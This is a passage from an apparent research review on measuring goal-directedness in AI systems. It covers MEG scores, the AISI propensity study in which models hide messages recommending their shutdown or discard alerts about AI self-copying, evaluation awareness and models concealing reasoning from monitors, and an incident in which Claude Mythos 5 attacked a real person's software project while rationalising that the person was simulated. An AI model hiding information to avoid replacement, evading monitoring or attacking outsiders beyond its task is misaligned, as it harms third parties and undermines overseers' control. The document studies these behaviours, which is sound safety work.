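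MEG = max over β of E_π[ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)],

where n is the number of actions. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the observed actions. Its average is the negative of the cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error in machine learning. The second subtracts the score of a random guess.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is ln 2, because exp(ln 2)/(exp(ln 2) + exp(−ln 2)) = 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a 50/50 guess. The score is the difference, 0.19.

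| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best β | Average log-probability | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100% | ∞ | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0% | −∞ | 0 | 0.69 |

In the last row, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that multiplying the score by −1 whenever a policy does worse than chance would distinguish the two.

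The score measures evidence of goal-directedness. Ten moves by the 80% mouse give a total of about 1.9, which means its behaviour is typically about seven times as likely under the cheese hypothesis as under random movement. Longer tasks allow higher scores, so raw scores from tasks of different lengths are hard to compare. Rescaling the utility function does not change the score, because doubling every value halves the best β. If the actions cannot affect the utility, the score is zero.

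In a task with many steps, U(a, s) must also include the value of what can happen later, which an algorithm calculates by working backwards from the last step. The algorithm then raises β if the real policy earns more utility than the predicted one, and lowers β if it earns less. For the 80% mouse, the algorithm stops when both policies earn an average utility of 0.6.

### When the utility function is unknown

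An observer who does not know the system's goal can search through many utility functions and keep the highest score. But if these functions can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so the score cannot distinguish between them. MacDermott and colleagues therefore have the experimenter choose the variables that the functions can refer to, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

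They tested both versions of the score in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a goal in the top right corner, a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size. For the unknown-utility score, they used a small neural network to represent the possible utility functions.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | Best MEG found by the search |
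|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward generally fell as the goal grew, because more policies could reach a larger goal, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The searched score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its path better than the real one. An agent can therefore score highly for a goal it was not trained to pursue. With one goal square, the search found a lower score than the true reward's, so it can miss the best explanation and gives only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

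In another CliffWorld experiment, the agent took some of its actions at random. When 10% were random, the score for the true reward was only 2.4, while the searched score was 26.1. A likely reason is that the formula treats mistakes that lose a lot of reward as much rarer than mistakes that lose little, whereas this agent's random actions were as likely to take it towards the cliff as anywhere else. A mostly competent agent can therefore score low if its mistakes don't follow the pattern the formula is based on.

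Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed a score that doesn't require specifying a goal. The score is how many times more likely a policy is to come from nearly optimising a randomly chosen reward function than from choosing a policy at random. They estimated this ratio with a classifier trained on policies produced in each way. If the classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy came from optimising a reward function, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In small artificial environments, one sign of a high score was that the policy seldom chose actions that left the agent where it was.

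They also trained a classifier on the internal activity of Llama-2-7B, Meta's language model. The classifier could distinguish versions fine-tuned on one word or word-part per text from versions fine-tuned on all of them, even on a different set of mathematics problems. This is weak evidence about goals, because training on fewer words doesn't necessarily make a model more goal-directed.

### Comparing performance with measured skills

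A model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these with the ratio

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return possible with the model's skills − random return).

A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its skills, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

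Everitt and colleagues tested the models in Blocksworld, a text-based world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. To find out how well a model could measure, they had it measure blocks as a separate task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well in the full task.

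Suppose there are four blocks. A tower of two random blocks is 15 cm tall on average, and a tower of the two tallest is 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but its towers average 16.35 cm, its score is (16.35 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measured badly could still score 1 by doing as well as its poor measurements allowed.

Another task was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible. In a third task, the model also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

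Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and their shortfall from 1 might have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then started building without doing so.

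Longer conversations did not explain most of the shortfall. The Gemini models generally did better when experimenters led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when the models had to organise the work themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of what its skills allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a stable property of a model. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, so the ranking might not hold on other tasks. The models are also old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. A low score also doesn't always show a lack of effort, because a model trained to finish quickly might stop measuring early.

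*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* accounts for another limit on ability, how accurately a model represents its surroundings. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had to reach a goal square in a grid. The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. This figure may overstate how many errors came from a faulty map, because the reconstruction labelled only about 70% of squares correctly, and some wrong moves would look right on an inaccurate map by chance.

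### A lookup table that copies an optimiser

Suppose we record every move a planner makes in its usual environment and store the moves in a lookup table. The table and the planner then have the same policy in that environment, so any score that depends only on behaviour there must be the same for both. Better statistics or more runs in the same environment will not distinguish the two.

Testing the table in a new environment helps only if we combine the results correctly. In a version of the icy-squares example, a planner can see whether the ice is ordinary or reversed. The lookup table contains only the planner's move on ordinary ice, which is to go right. The MEG formula gives these scores.

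| | Ordinary ice alone | Reversed ice alone | Both, with a single β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Lookup table | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

On reversed ice, the table always makes the worse choice, which counts as perfect avoidance and earns the maximum score. The difference shows only when a single β is used for both kinds of ice, because the table then makes the better choice exactly half the time. MacDermott and colleagues leave extending MEG to altered environments for future work.

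The other measures also need several environments to separate an optimiser from a heuristic that copies it.

| Measure | One environment | Several environments |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues' criterion | Gives no verdict | Detects a copy that fails to adapt |
| MEG | Same score for planner and copy | Lower score for the copy if one β covers all environments |
| Everitt and colleagues' GD | Same score if their measured skills match | Lower score for the copy, unless its measured skills fall too |
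| Xu and Rivera's ratio, from behaviour | Same score for planner and copy | Can differ if the classifier sees behaviour in all of them |

A larger table could store a move for each kind of ice and score 0.69 again. As with the trillion maze layouts, a high score across enough varied environments makes a lookup table implausible but does not rule out a short general rule.

### Untested goals and untested situations

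A competent agent can also score zero if the experimenter tests the wrong goal. If the mouse always goes to a bowl of water placed independently of the cheese, it will move towards the cheese half the time and score 0 for cheese, but 0.69 for water. Searching for an unknown utility function would find this only if the experimenter had included water among the target variables. Everitt and colleagues test only the goal in the prompt, so they would also miss the water goal.

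GPT-OSS-20B showed a milder version of this problem. Reflecting or rotating the grid made no significant difference to its performance, as we would expect if it were pursuing the goal square. With a useless key added to the grid, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The success rate alone would not have revealed this attraction.

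A score from the training distribution can be misleading in the same way. Suppose each maze is a choice between two directions, with the door in one of them. In 99% of mazes the door is red, and in the other 1% it is blue and there is a red object in the other direction. An agent that pursues red things goes to the door 99% of the time, so its MEG for reaching doors is

ln 2 + 0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.64,

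close to the maximum of 0.69. If half the doors were blue, its score would be 0.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no choice of goals can settle whether a system is goal-directed. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and an experimenter can always describe a goal more finely. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it moves, so that random movement looks the same as a determined search for the black hole. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system, and that a score shows only how well a particular model fits the system.

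Their examples show that a score is meaningless without a list of the goals, actions and environments behind it. But two experimenters who agree on that list will get the same number, apart from sampling error, and testing in more environments can distinguish many of the goals that still fit the behaviour. For example, replacing the cheese with another food would show whether the mouse wanted cheese in particular. In the black hole, however, no behaviour could be evidence for or against the goal, so the experimenter would have to test the mouse somewhere it could escape.

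## Varying the circumstances of language-model agents

A language-model agent's environment consists mostly of text, so an experimenter can change one feature of it and leave the rest alone. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed 23 language models in 11 simulated work settings, randomly varied 12 features of the situation, and collected 628,653 runs. In biological terms, which the paper does not use, this is a reaction-norm experiment, with the models as genotypes and the combinations of features as environments.

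Each setting gave the model an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning acting on its own against norms or people's intentions. In one, the model chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and it can hide one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it filters spam and can discard a security alert about an AI copying itself to outside computers. GPT-5 judged each run against a written description of the behaviour and classified 21% as unsanctioned.

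Järviniemi and colleagues were more interested in how this rate changes than in the rate itself. If a model resists shutdown in a scenario designed to provoke resistance, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the prompt may be so unusual that it could push the model into almost any behaviour. Removing the threat of shutdown while keeping everything else the same helps to separate the two explanations.

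### The twelve factors

The researchers called six of the factors strategic because they affect how useful the unsanctioned action would be to an agent with goals of its own. They based the choice on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals tend to share some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. They described the division as a judgement call.

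| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Goal instruction: whether the operator gives the model a goal | Anti-misalignment instruction: whether the operator tells it to avoid actions people would not want |
| Goal conflict: whether people in the scenario have goals that clash with the model's | Independence instruction: whether it should act alone or consult people |
| Threat: whether someone plans to replace or restrict an AI | Reasoning instruction: how it should think about the task |
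| Oversight: whether a person will review its actions | Filler: how much irrelevant material it sees |
| Efficacy: whether the unsanctioned action would have its intended effect | Date: when the scenario takes place |
| Reasoning privacy: whether people can read its written reasoning | Tag: the label it puts around its reasoning |

Each factor had between two and eight possible values, which makes about 7.4 million combinations in a setting where all 12 factors apply. That is too many to test, but the experimenters drew each factor's value independently of the others, so a statistical model can estimate the effect of one factor from runs in which the other 11 vary.

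### Odds ratios

The statistical model is a logistic regression,

P(unsanctioned) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))).

Here b is the baseline for one language model in one work setting, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the amount that factor i adds at its current value. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A rate of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If a factor's value of c rises by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, the odds are multiplied by an odds ratio of 1.5, whatever values the other factors have.

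| Starting rate | Rate after an odds ratio of 1.5 | Rate after an odds ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 27% | 33% |
| 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 86% | 89% |

An odds ratio of 2 nearly doubles the rate of a rare behaviour, but it cannot double a rate that is already 80%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to differences in percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than one from 50% to 54%. The choice of scale also affects whether two models seem to respond differently. If one model starts at 1% and the other at 50%, an odds ratio of 1.5 adds half a percentage point to the first and ten points to the second. A variance partition of the rates would then show an interaction that disappears on the scale of odds.

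To summarise many models at once, the researchers gave each pair of model and work setting its own b but assumed that each factor had the same effect in every pair. Opposite responses can then cancel out, which probably happened with filler. Adding this irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and hardly changed it in Google's.

### How much of the behaviour is strategic

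The researchers then asked how much of the predictable variation came from the strategic factors. They fitted the regression four times to each language model's data, using only the strategic factors, only the non-strategic ones, all 12, or none. Each fit has a log-likelihood, which is higher when the regression gives more probability to what the model actually did. Let A′, B′ and C′ be the improvements over the fit with no factors from using the strategic factors, the non-strategic factors and all of them. The strategic share is

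(A′ − B′ + C′) / 2C′.

Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 30, the non-strategic ones alone by 25, and all of them together by 60. The strategic factors improve the fit by 30 if we add them first and by 60 − 25 = 35 if we add them last. The average is 32.5, or 54% of 60, and the formula gives the same answer. Game theorists call this way of dividing credit the Shapley value.

In 17 of the 23 models, the strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the explained variation on average, with most of these models falling between 30% and 70%. The data for the other six were too sparse to give a meaningful share.

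The figure of one half depends heavily on the design. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, acknowledges that other factors might have produced a different split. A different mix of settings might have done so too, just as the variance in a reaction norm depends on how common each environment is. For example, explicit instructions to avoid unwanted or misaligned actions appeared in only 15% of runs, and would probably have explained more of the variation if they had appeared in half.

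That half is also a share of only what the regression explains. Järviniemi and colleagues ran some combinations 30 times each to estimate how well the best possible formula could predict the results. Even with extra details of each work setting added, the regression captured on average roughly half of what was predictable, and the 12 factors alone often captured much less.

Goal instructions, goal conflict, anti-misalignment instructions and independence instructions had the largest individual effects. According to AISI, the first two each changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. AISI also fitted the regression separately to each of the 253 pairs of model and work setting. Where goal instructions or goal conflict had a clear effect, it went in the expected direction 92% of the time, which is hard to attribute to the quirks of one scenario. Threats and reasoning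 privacy had less consistent effects. Rewording the user's request made almost no difference, so the models were not simply reacting to surface details of the prompt.

The researchers divided the models into four groups by capability and found no clear trend in the strategic share. The most capable group included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are now about a year old. Goal conflict did seem to matter more in the stronger models.

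### Benign explanations of goal conflict

Much of that trend came from one scenario, in which an employee asks an AI assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Failing to send the email in time counts as unsanctioned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send it in 53% of runs, but almost never when there was no goal conflict. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the Claude models often asked the employee for clarification instead of sending the email. Asking for clarification is a reasonable response to a tense situation and doesn't require a hidden goal.

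In one long transcript, Sonnet 4.5 weighed the employee's request against its operator's instruction to be wary of harming the company's interests. Both came from people with some authority over the model, so a conflict described in the experiment as one between the AI and humans can be a conflict between two sets of human instructions. A model that tries to obey both will sometimes fail to satisfy one of them.

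Three other scenarios had similar problems. In one, the model could report apparent corporate espionage to someone claiming to be from the US Department of Justice, which a well-meaning assistant might do. In the spam scenario, a model might sincerely believe that a theatrical security alert was spam or a test. In the third, the model had to review transcripts for cheating by copies of itself before deployment. Many models failed to read all the transcripts, and Llama 3.3 70B recommended going ahead in 7,107 of 7,118 runs. A rate that high may reflect the model's ability or diligence more than its loyalty to its copies.

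When the researchers left out these four scenarios, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly in the two more capable groups, and the strategic share fell. The results barely changed in the two less capable groups. The rise with capability is therefore weak evidence that more capable models are more inclined to act against people, although ambiguous scenarios do not explain all of the effect of goal conflict.

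Obedience remains a possible explanation even in the clearer scenarios, because the goal usually came from the operator's instructions. This explanation would gain support if conflict mattered only when the operator had assigned a goal, but the main regression cannot test that because it treats the factors as acting separately.

AISI concludes that the results support claims that earlier one-off examples of bad behaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment. The paper is more cautious and says it provides no direct evidence on questions such as whether models are scheming. This caution seems right, because a model might hide a message to serve a goal, or because a paragraph about conflict makes hiding it a more obvious next step in the story. Telling these explanations apart would require explicit models of beliefs and goals that predict strategic choices, which Järviniemi and colleagues did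 not manage to build.

### Whether the action would work

Varying action efficacy tests more directly whether an agent responds to consequences or to a story. The unsanctioned action would have its intended effect in some runs but not in others, for example because the user was due to meet the recipient later that day, so withholding an email would not keep the information from them.

This resembles the contingency tests, in which a goal-directed rat presses a lever less once pressing gains it nothing. If a model hides information to keep someone from learning it, it should hide it less often when the person will learn it anyway. But efficacy had only a small effect on unsanctioned behaviour. The researchers take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences and responded more to prominent parts of the story.

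They do not know whether the models believed that the action would fail, or had any belief about it. They also note that the information about efficacy was often more subtle than the information about threats and goal conflict, which sometimes ran to several paragraphs. The models may therefore have persisted because they missed this information, just as a rat that had not noticed the change in the lever would keep pressing.

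Another result from the study bears on the first caveat. Efficacy and goal conflict had effects of about the same size on how often the Claude 4.5 models mentioned that they might be in a test. These models therefore seem to have registered the information about efficacy in some way, although they may not have drawn the intended conclusion from it.

A planner might also take an action that will probably fail if the penalty for trying is small. Suppose success earns 10 points and each attempt loses 1 point. Reducing the chance of success from 90% to 20% cuts the expected gain from 8 points to 1, but the planner still makes the attempt. Some versions of the "ineffective" condition were like this, with a delay or a second reviewer who would probably catch the error. A stronger test would make the action certain to fail, state this as prominently as the threat, and attach some penalty to the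 action. Until someone runs such a test, the result is evidence against strongly consequence-driven behaviour in these scenarios but does not rule it out.

### Circular analysis

The first versions of the scenarios typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers had to revise them until some appeared. This risks circular analysis, in which the data used to choose a scenario also serve as evidence about it.

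Suppose an experimenter writes 20 versions of a scenario in which someone threatens to replace the model, and runs each version 20 times. In every version, the true rate of the behaviour being studied is 5%. There is a 79% chance that at least one version will show the behaviour in three or more runs, a rate of 15% or higher. The experimenter keeps that version, removes the threat, runs it again and finds a rate of about 5%. The threat had no effect, though it seems to have tripled the rate. The second result is lower only because the first was high by chance, an effect known as regression to the mean.

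Rerunning the chosen version with the threat would remove this error but not a related one. The experimenter may have tuned the wording to work especially well alongside a threat. Almost any change to the scenario, including removing the threat, would then reduce the behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against both problems by testing each revision on random combinations of the factors and keeping changes that raised the average rate rather than the rate in one favoured condition. They also chose the models for these trials at random and registered their research questions in advance.

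The researchers did not draw all settings equally often. Goal conflict was present in 75% of runs and the unsanctioned action was effective in 85%, so the researchers got more feedback about these settings while revising. This could still lead them to overestimate how much these settings increase unsanctioned behaviour. That bias would exaggerate the effect of goal conflict, but it cannot explain why efficacy had so little effect, because it would have exaggerated that effect too.

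These precautions make comparisons within the scenarios fairer, but the scenarios are still not typical of ordinary use. The researchers are unsure how far the results apply outside situations built to produce bad behaviour.

### Evaluation awareness as a response to a cue

A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this to people changing their behaviour in psychology experiments because they know they are being studied. The problem for a reaction norm is that every measurement comes from a test, while the behaviour of interest occurs in deployment.

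The model responds to cues, such as an implausible company or a suspiciously convenient opportunity, rather than to the fact of being tested. It could therefore mistake a strange but real situation for a test, much as *Daphnia* grew helmets in tanks without predators.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, which is noticing the cue, from evaluation sensitivity, which is changing behaviour because of it. A model that always spots tests but behaves the same anyway has high awareness and no sensitivity. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and 10% when it does not, and that it suspects a test in 90% of tests but only 5% of real tasks. Its misbehaviour rate will be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% in tests and 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55% in real use.

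In *Propensity Inference*, GPT-5 searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. The Claude 4.5 models showed the highest rates. Opus 4.5 raised the possibility in 30% of the runs examined, ranging from 2% to 69% across scenarios. Goal conflict changed the odds of suspicion by a factor of two at most, less than the researchers expected given how heavily the scenarios emphasised it. The study did not estimate whether suspecting a test changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour, because the data were too weak.

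The researchers assigned one of eight reasoning tags at random, which allows a small, direct test of sensitivity to a detail that does not change the task. The tag "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING", which is common in published alignment tests, had a small but detectable effect on unsanctioned behaviour in the most capable group of models. This fits the suspicion among researchers that models have learned to treat the tag as a sign of a test.

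Counting written suspicions works only if models write down what they suspect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. It summarises a technical paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), which found that some were weakening faster than expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes some of the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI also found that models sometimes respond to a closely related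 cue, behaving differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

Evaluators have therefore begun to look for test awareness inside the network. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that interpretability tools showed a Claude Mythos model recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour with no trace in its written reasoning. cheema discusses Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2, which came from an automated investigator with access to the model's internal activity. The investigator linked test awareness to a particular choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, and the size of the gap between its behaviour in tests and in deployment depends on this.

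### Replaying an incident

An experimenter can measure sensitivity by changing how real a situation appears. An incident at AISI in July 2026 gave researchers a reason to do so. During a cybersecurity test with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. AISI's *Incident Report* states that AISI ran this challenge 122 times across several models and found unsanctioned actions against outsiders in ten runs. Nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

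In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the person as a simulated part of the exercise. If that belief caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. To the summary of past work that the model relied on in long tasks, they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the person was real and unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the person and the limits of the task.

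The two measurements gave very different reaction norms. After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the task. But its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every run observed.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Even so, the model responded far more to a direct prohibition than to the facts that would justify one. This matters for forecasting because a developer can't write a prohibition for every situation in advance.

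Two different policies could make a model behave the same whether or not the target is a real person. The model might continue with its current plan out of something like habit. Or it might optimise only for finishing the task, in which case whether the person is real makes no difference to its objective. The experiment counts against the simplest benign explanation, that the model was mistaken about who was real, but it does not show which policy the model followed.

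Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the model's justifications about whether the person was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file meant for an AI coding assistant that the project's maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would allow the attack to go ahead, whereas random errors should sometimes favour the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the model probably reasoned this way to complete the task, though they describe their evidence about the cause as indirect.

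A weaker version of the honest-mistake explanation remains possible. The replays really were simulations, and a model can answer one way when asked and conclude something else in the middle of a long task. The gap between answers and actions also depended partly on the question. The researchers found clear evidence of a gap in three models when they asked only whether the person was real, and found a gap in six of the seven models they compared when they asked whether an attack would cause harm.

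They also ran eight models in 100 similar new simulated scenarios and recorded how often each model tried to complete an attack on an outsider.

| Model | Tried to complete an attack | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
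| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but if their stated reasons are accurate, they should behave differently in scenarios where an attack is easier. Stopping because a plan looks unlikely to work is also the kind of response to consequences that varying the efficacy factor did not reveal. However, the scenarios differ in many ways, and a model's account of its reasons may be wrong.

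GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. The improvement in Anthropic's later models raises the opposite problem, because it may partly reflect better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues cannot tell how much of the fall from 60% this explains. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 said the same about a real person.

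## Planning inside game-playing networks

The replays of the AISI incident could not show whether Mythos 5 kept attacking out of something like habit or because the attack served its task. Behavioural tests often cannot distinguish between such explanations, so some researchers look for planning inside the network. They have made good progress with games, where the rules are exact and a computer can often work out the best moves, so researchers know what a plan should contain.

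### Probes, interventions and extra time

For each input, a network computes a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from these numbers, such as the direction in which an agent will later push a box. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score,

lₖ = wₖ · g,

where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights that the probe has learned. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose g = (0.5, 0.2), the weights for "left" are (1, 0) and those for "right" are (0, 1). The scores are 0.5 and 0.2, so the probe reads "left".

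A probe may succeed by computing the answer from a description of the board in the activations, even if the network never computes it. Researchers check this by training a second probe on the board itself, or on the activations of a copy of the network with random weights. The network may also contain the information without using it, so researchers change the activations and observe the agent's behaviour. Adding the probe's weights for "right" to the activations gives (0.5, 1.2), which the probe classifies as "right". If the agent then pushes the box right, the activations were guiding its behaviour. Other interventions set some activations to zero (ablation) or replace them with activations from a different input (activation patching).

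A third test gives the network extra computation steps before its first move. A search that improves its plan step by step should benefit from them, whereas a lookup table would give the same answer regardless. Improvement alone is weak evidence of search, because a network that passes information slowly across the board might also gain from extra steps without comparing any plans.

A model's written plan cannot replace these methods. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model that wrote out its look-ahead on a noughts-and-crosses board and chose the best move, but miscounted the pieces.

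### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It cannot pull, so one wrong push can leave a box stuck and the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from rewards alone. The agent's network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

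The Sokoban agent is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. Any planning it does had to develop during training. TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues give as an example of a network that optimises, instead has a tree search built into its design.

Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers were the four directions and "never". A probe that read only the 32 numbers for one square therefore had 160 weights, yet it did far better than probes that read the board directly.

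Together, the answers for all the squares made a map of arrows, and most of the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the map first showed a short route that was blocked, then a longer one that worked. This suggests that the agent evaluates its plans, although the evidence consists of individual examples.

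The interventions are stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The success rates for interventions on the third layer were as follows.

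| | Weights from trained probes | Weights from random probes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way round | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way round | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Interventions on the first layer redirected the box less reliably, in 56.2% of cases compared with 31.5% for random weights.

The agent also used extra time as a planner would. When the experimenters held it still for five steps, which gave it 15 more passes through the network, the arrows matched its later behaviour more and more closely. Across 50 snapshots from early in training, extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the stage when the probes could first decode its plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that such an agent often "paces" before acting, which gives it time to refine its plan.

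The agent also formed routes in situations that training had not included. It did so in levels with more than four boxes, in levels where walls appeared or vanished partway through, and when the experimenters removed the agent's own figure from the board. A stored response to familiar layouts would be unlikely to produce these routes.

### The algorithm on a small grid

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network of the same design makes its plans. The researchers could read the plans without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, record future moves. A high value in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right.

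The network updates the channels with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the old values of that square and its neighbours. The table below shows a simplified example with one box, one target and two walls. The example ignores where the agent has to stand, and the arrows show the finished plan.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Box ↓ | Floor | Wall |
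| **Middle** | ↓ | Wall | Floor |
| **Bottom** | → | → | Target |

1. Kernels that read the board start the plan at both ends. The box's square gets a positive value for "down" and for "right". The square to the left of the target gets one for "right" and the square above the target gets one for "down", because a box pushed that way would land on the target.
2. Other kernels extend each chain by one square at a time. From the box, "down" spreads down the left-hand column and "right" spreads along the top row. From the target, "right" spreads back to the bottom left corner and "down" spreads up towards the top right.
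3. The wall in the top right corner produces negative values. The kernels that extended the chains now carry these values back along them, so "right" weakens in the top row and "down" weakens in the right-hand column.
4. The chain of "down" moves from the box reaches the bottom left corner. A kernel for turns joins it there to the chain of "right" moves that leads to the target.
5. On the box's square, "down" is now stronger than "right". The two channels suppress each other, so the stronger one wins and the agent pushes the box down.

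In the real network, these steps overlap and the values change gradually. The kernels for continuing straight have larger weights than those for turning, so a chain usually turns only when something blocks it. When boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times, the network keeps the later move in a separate long-term channel until the earlier one is over.

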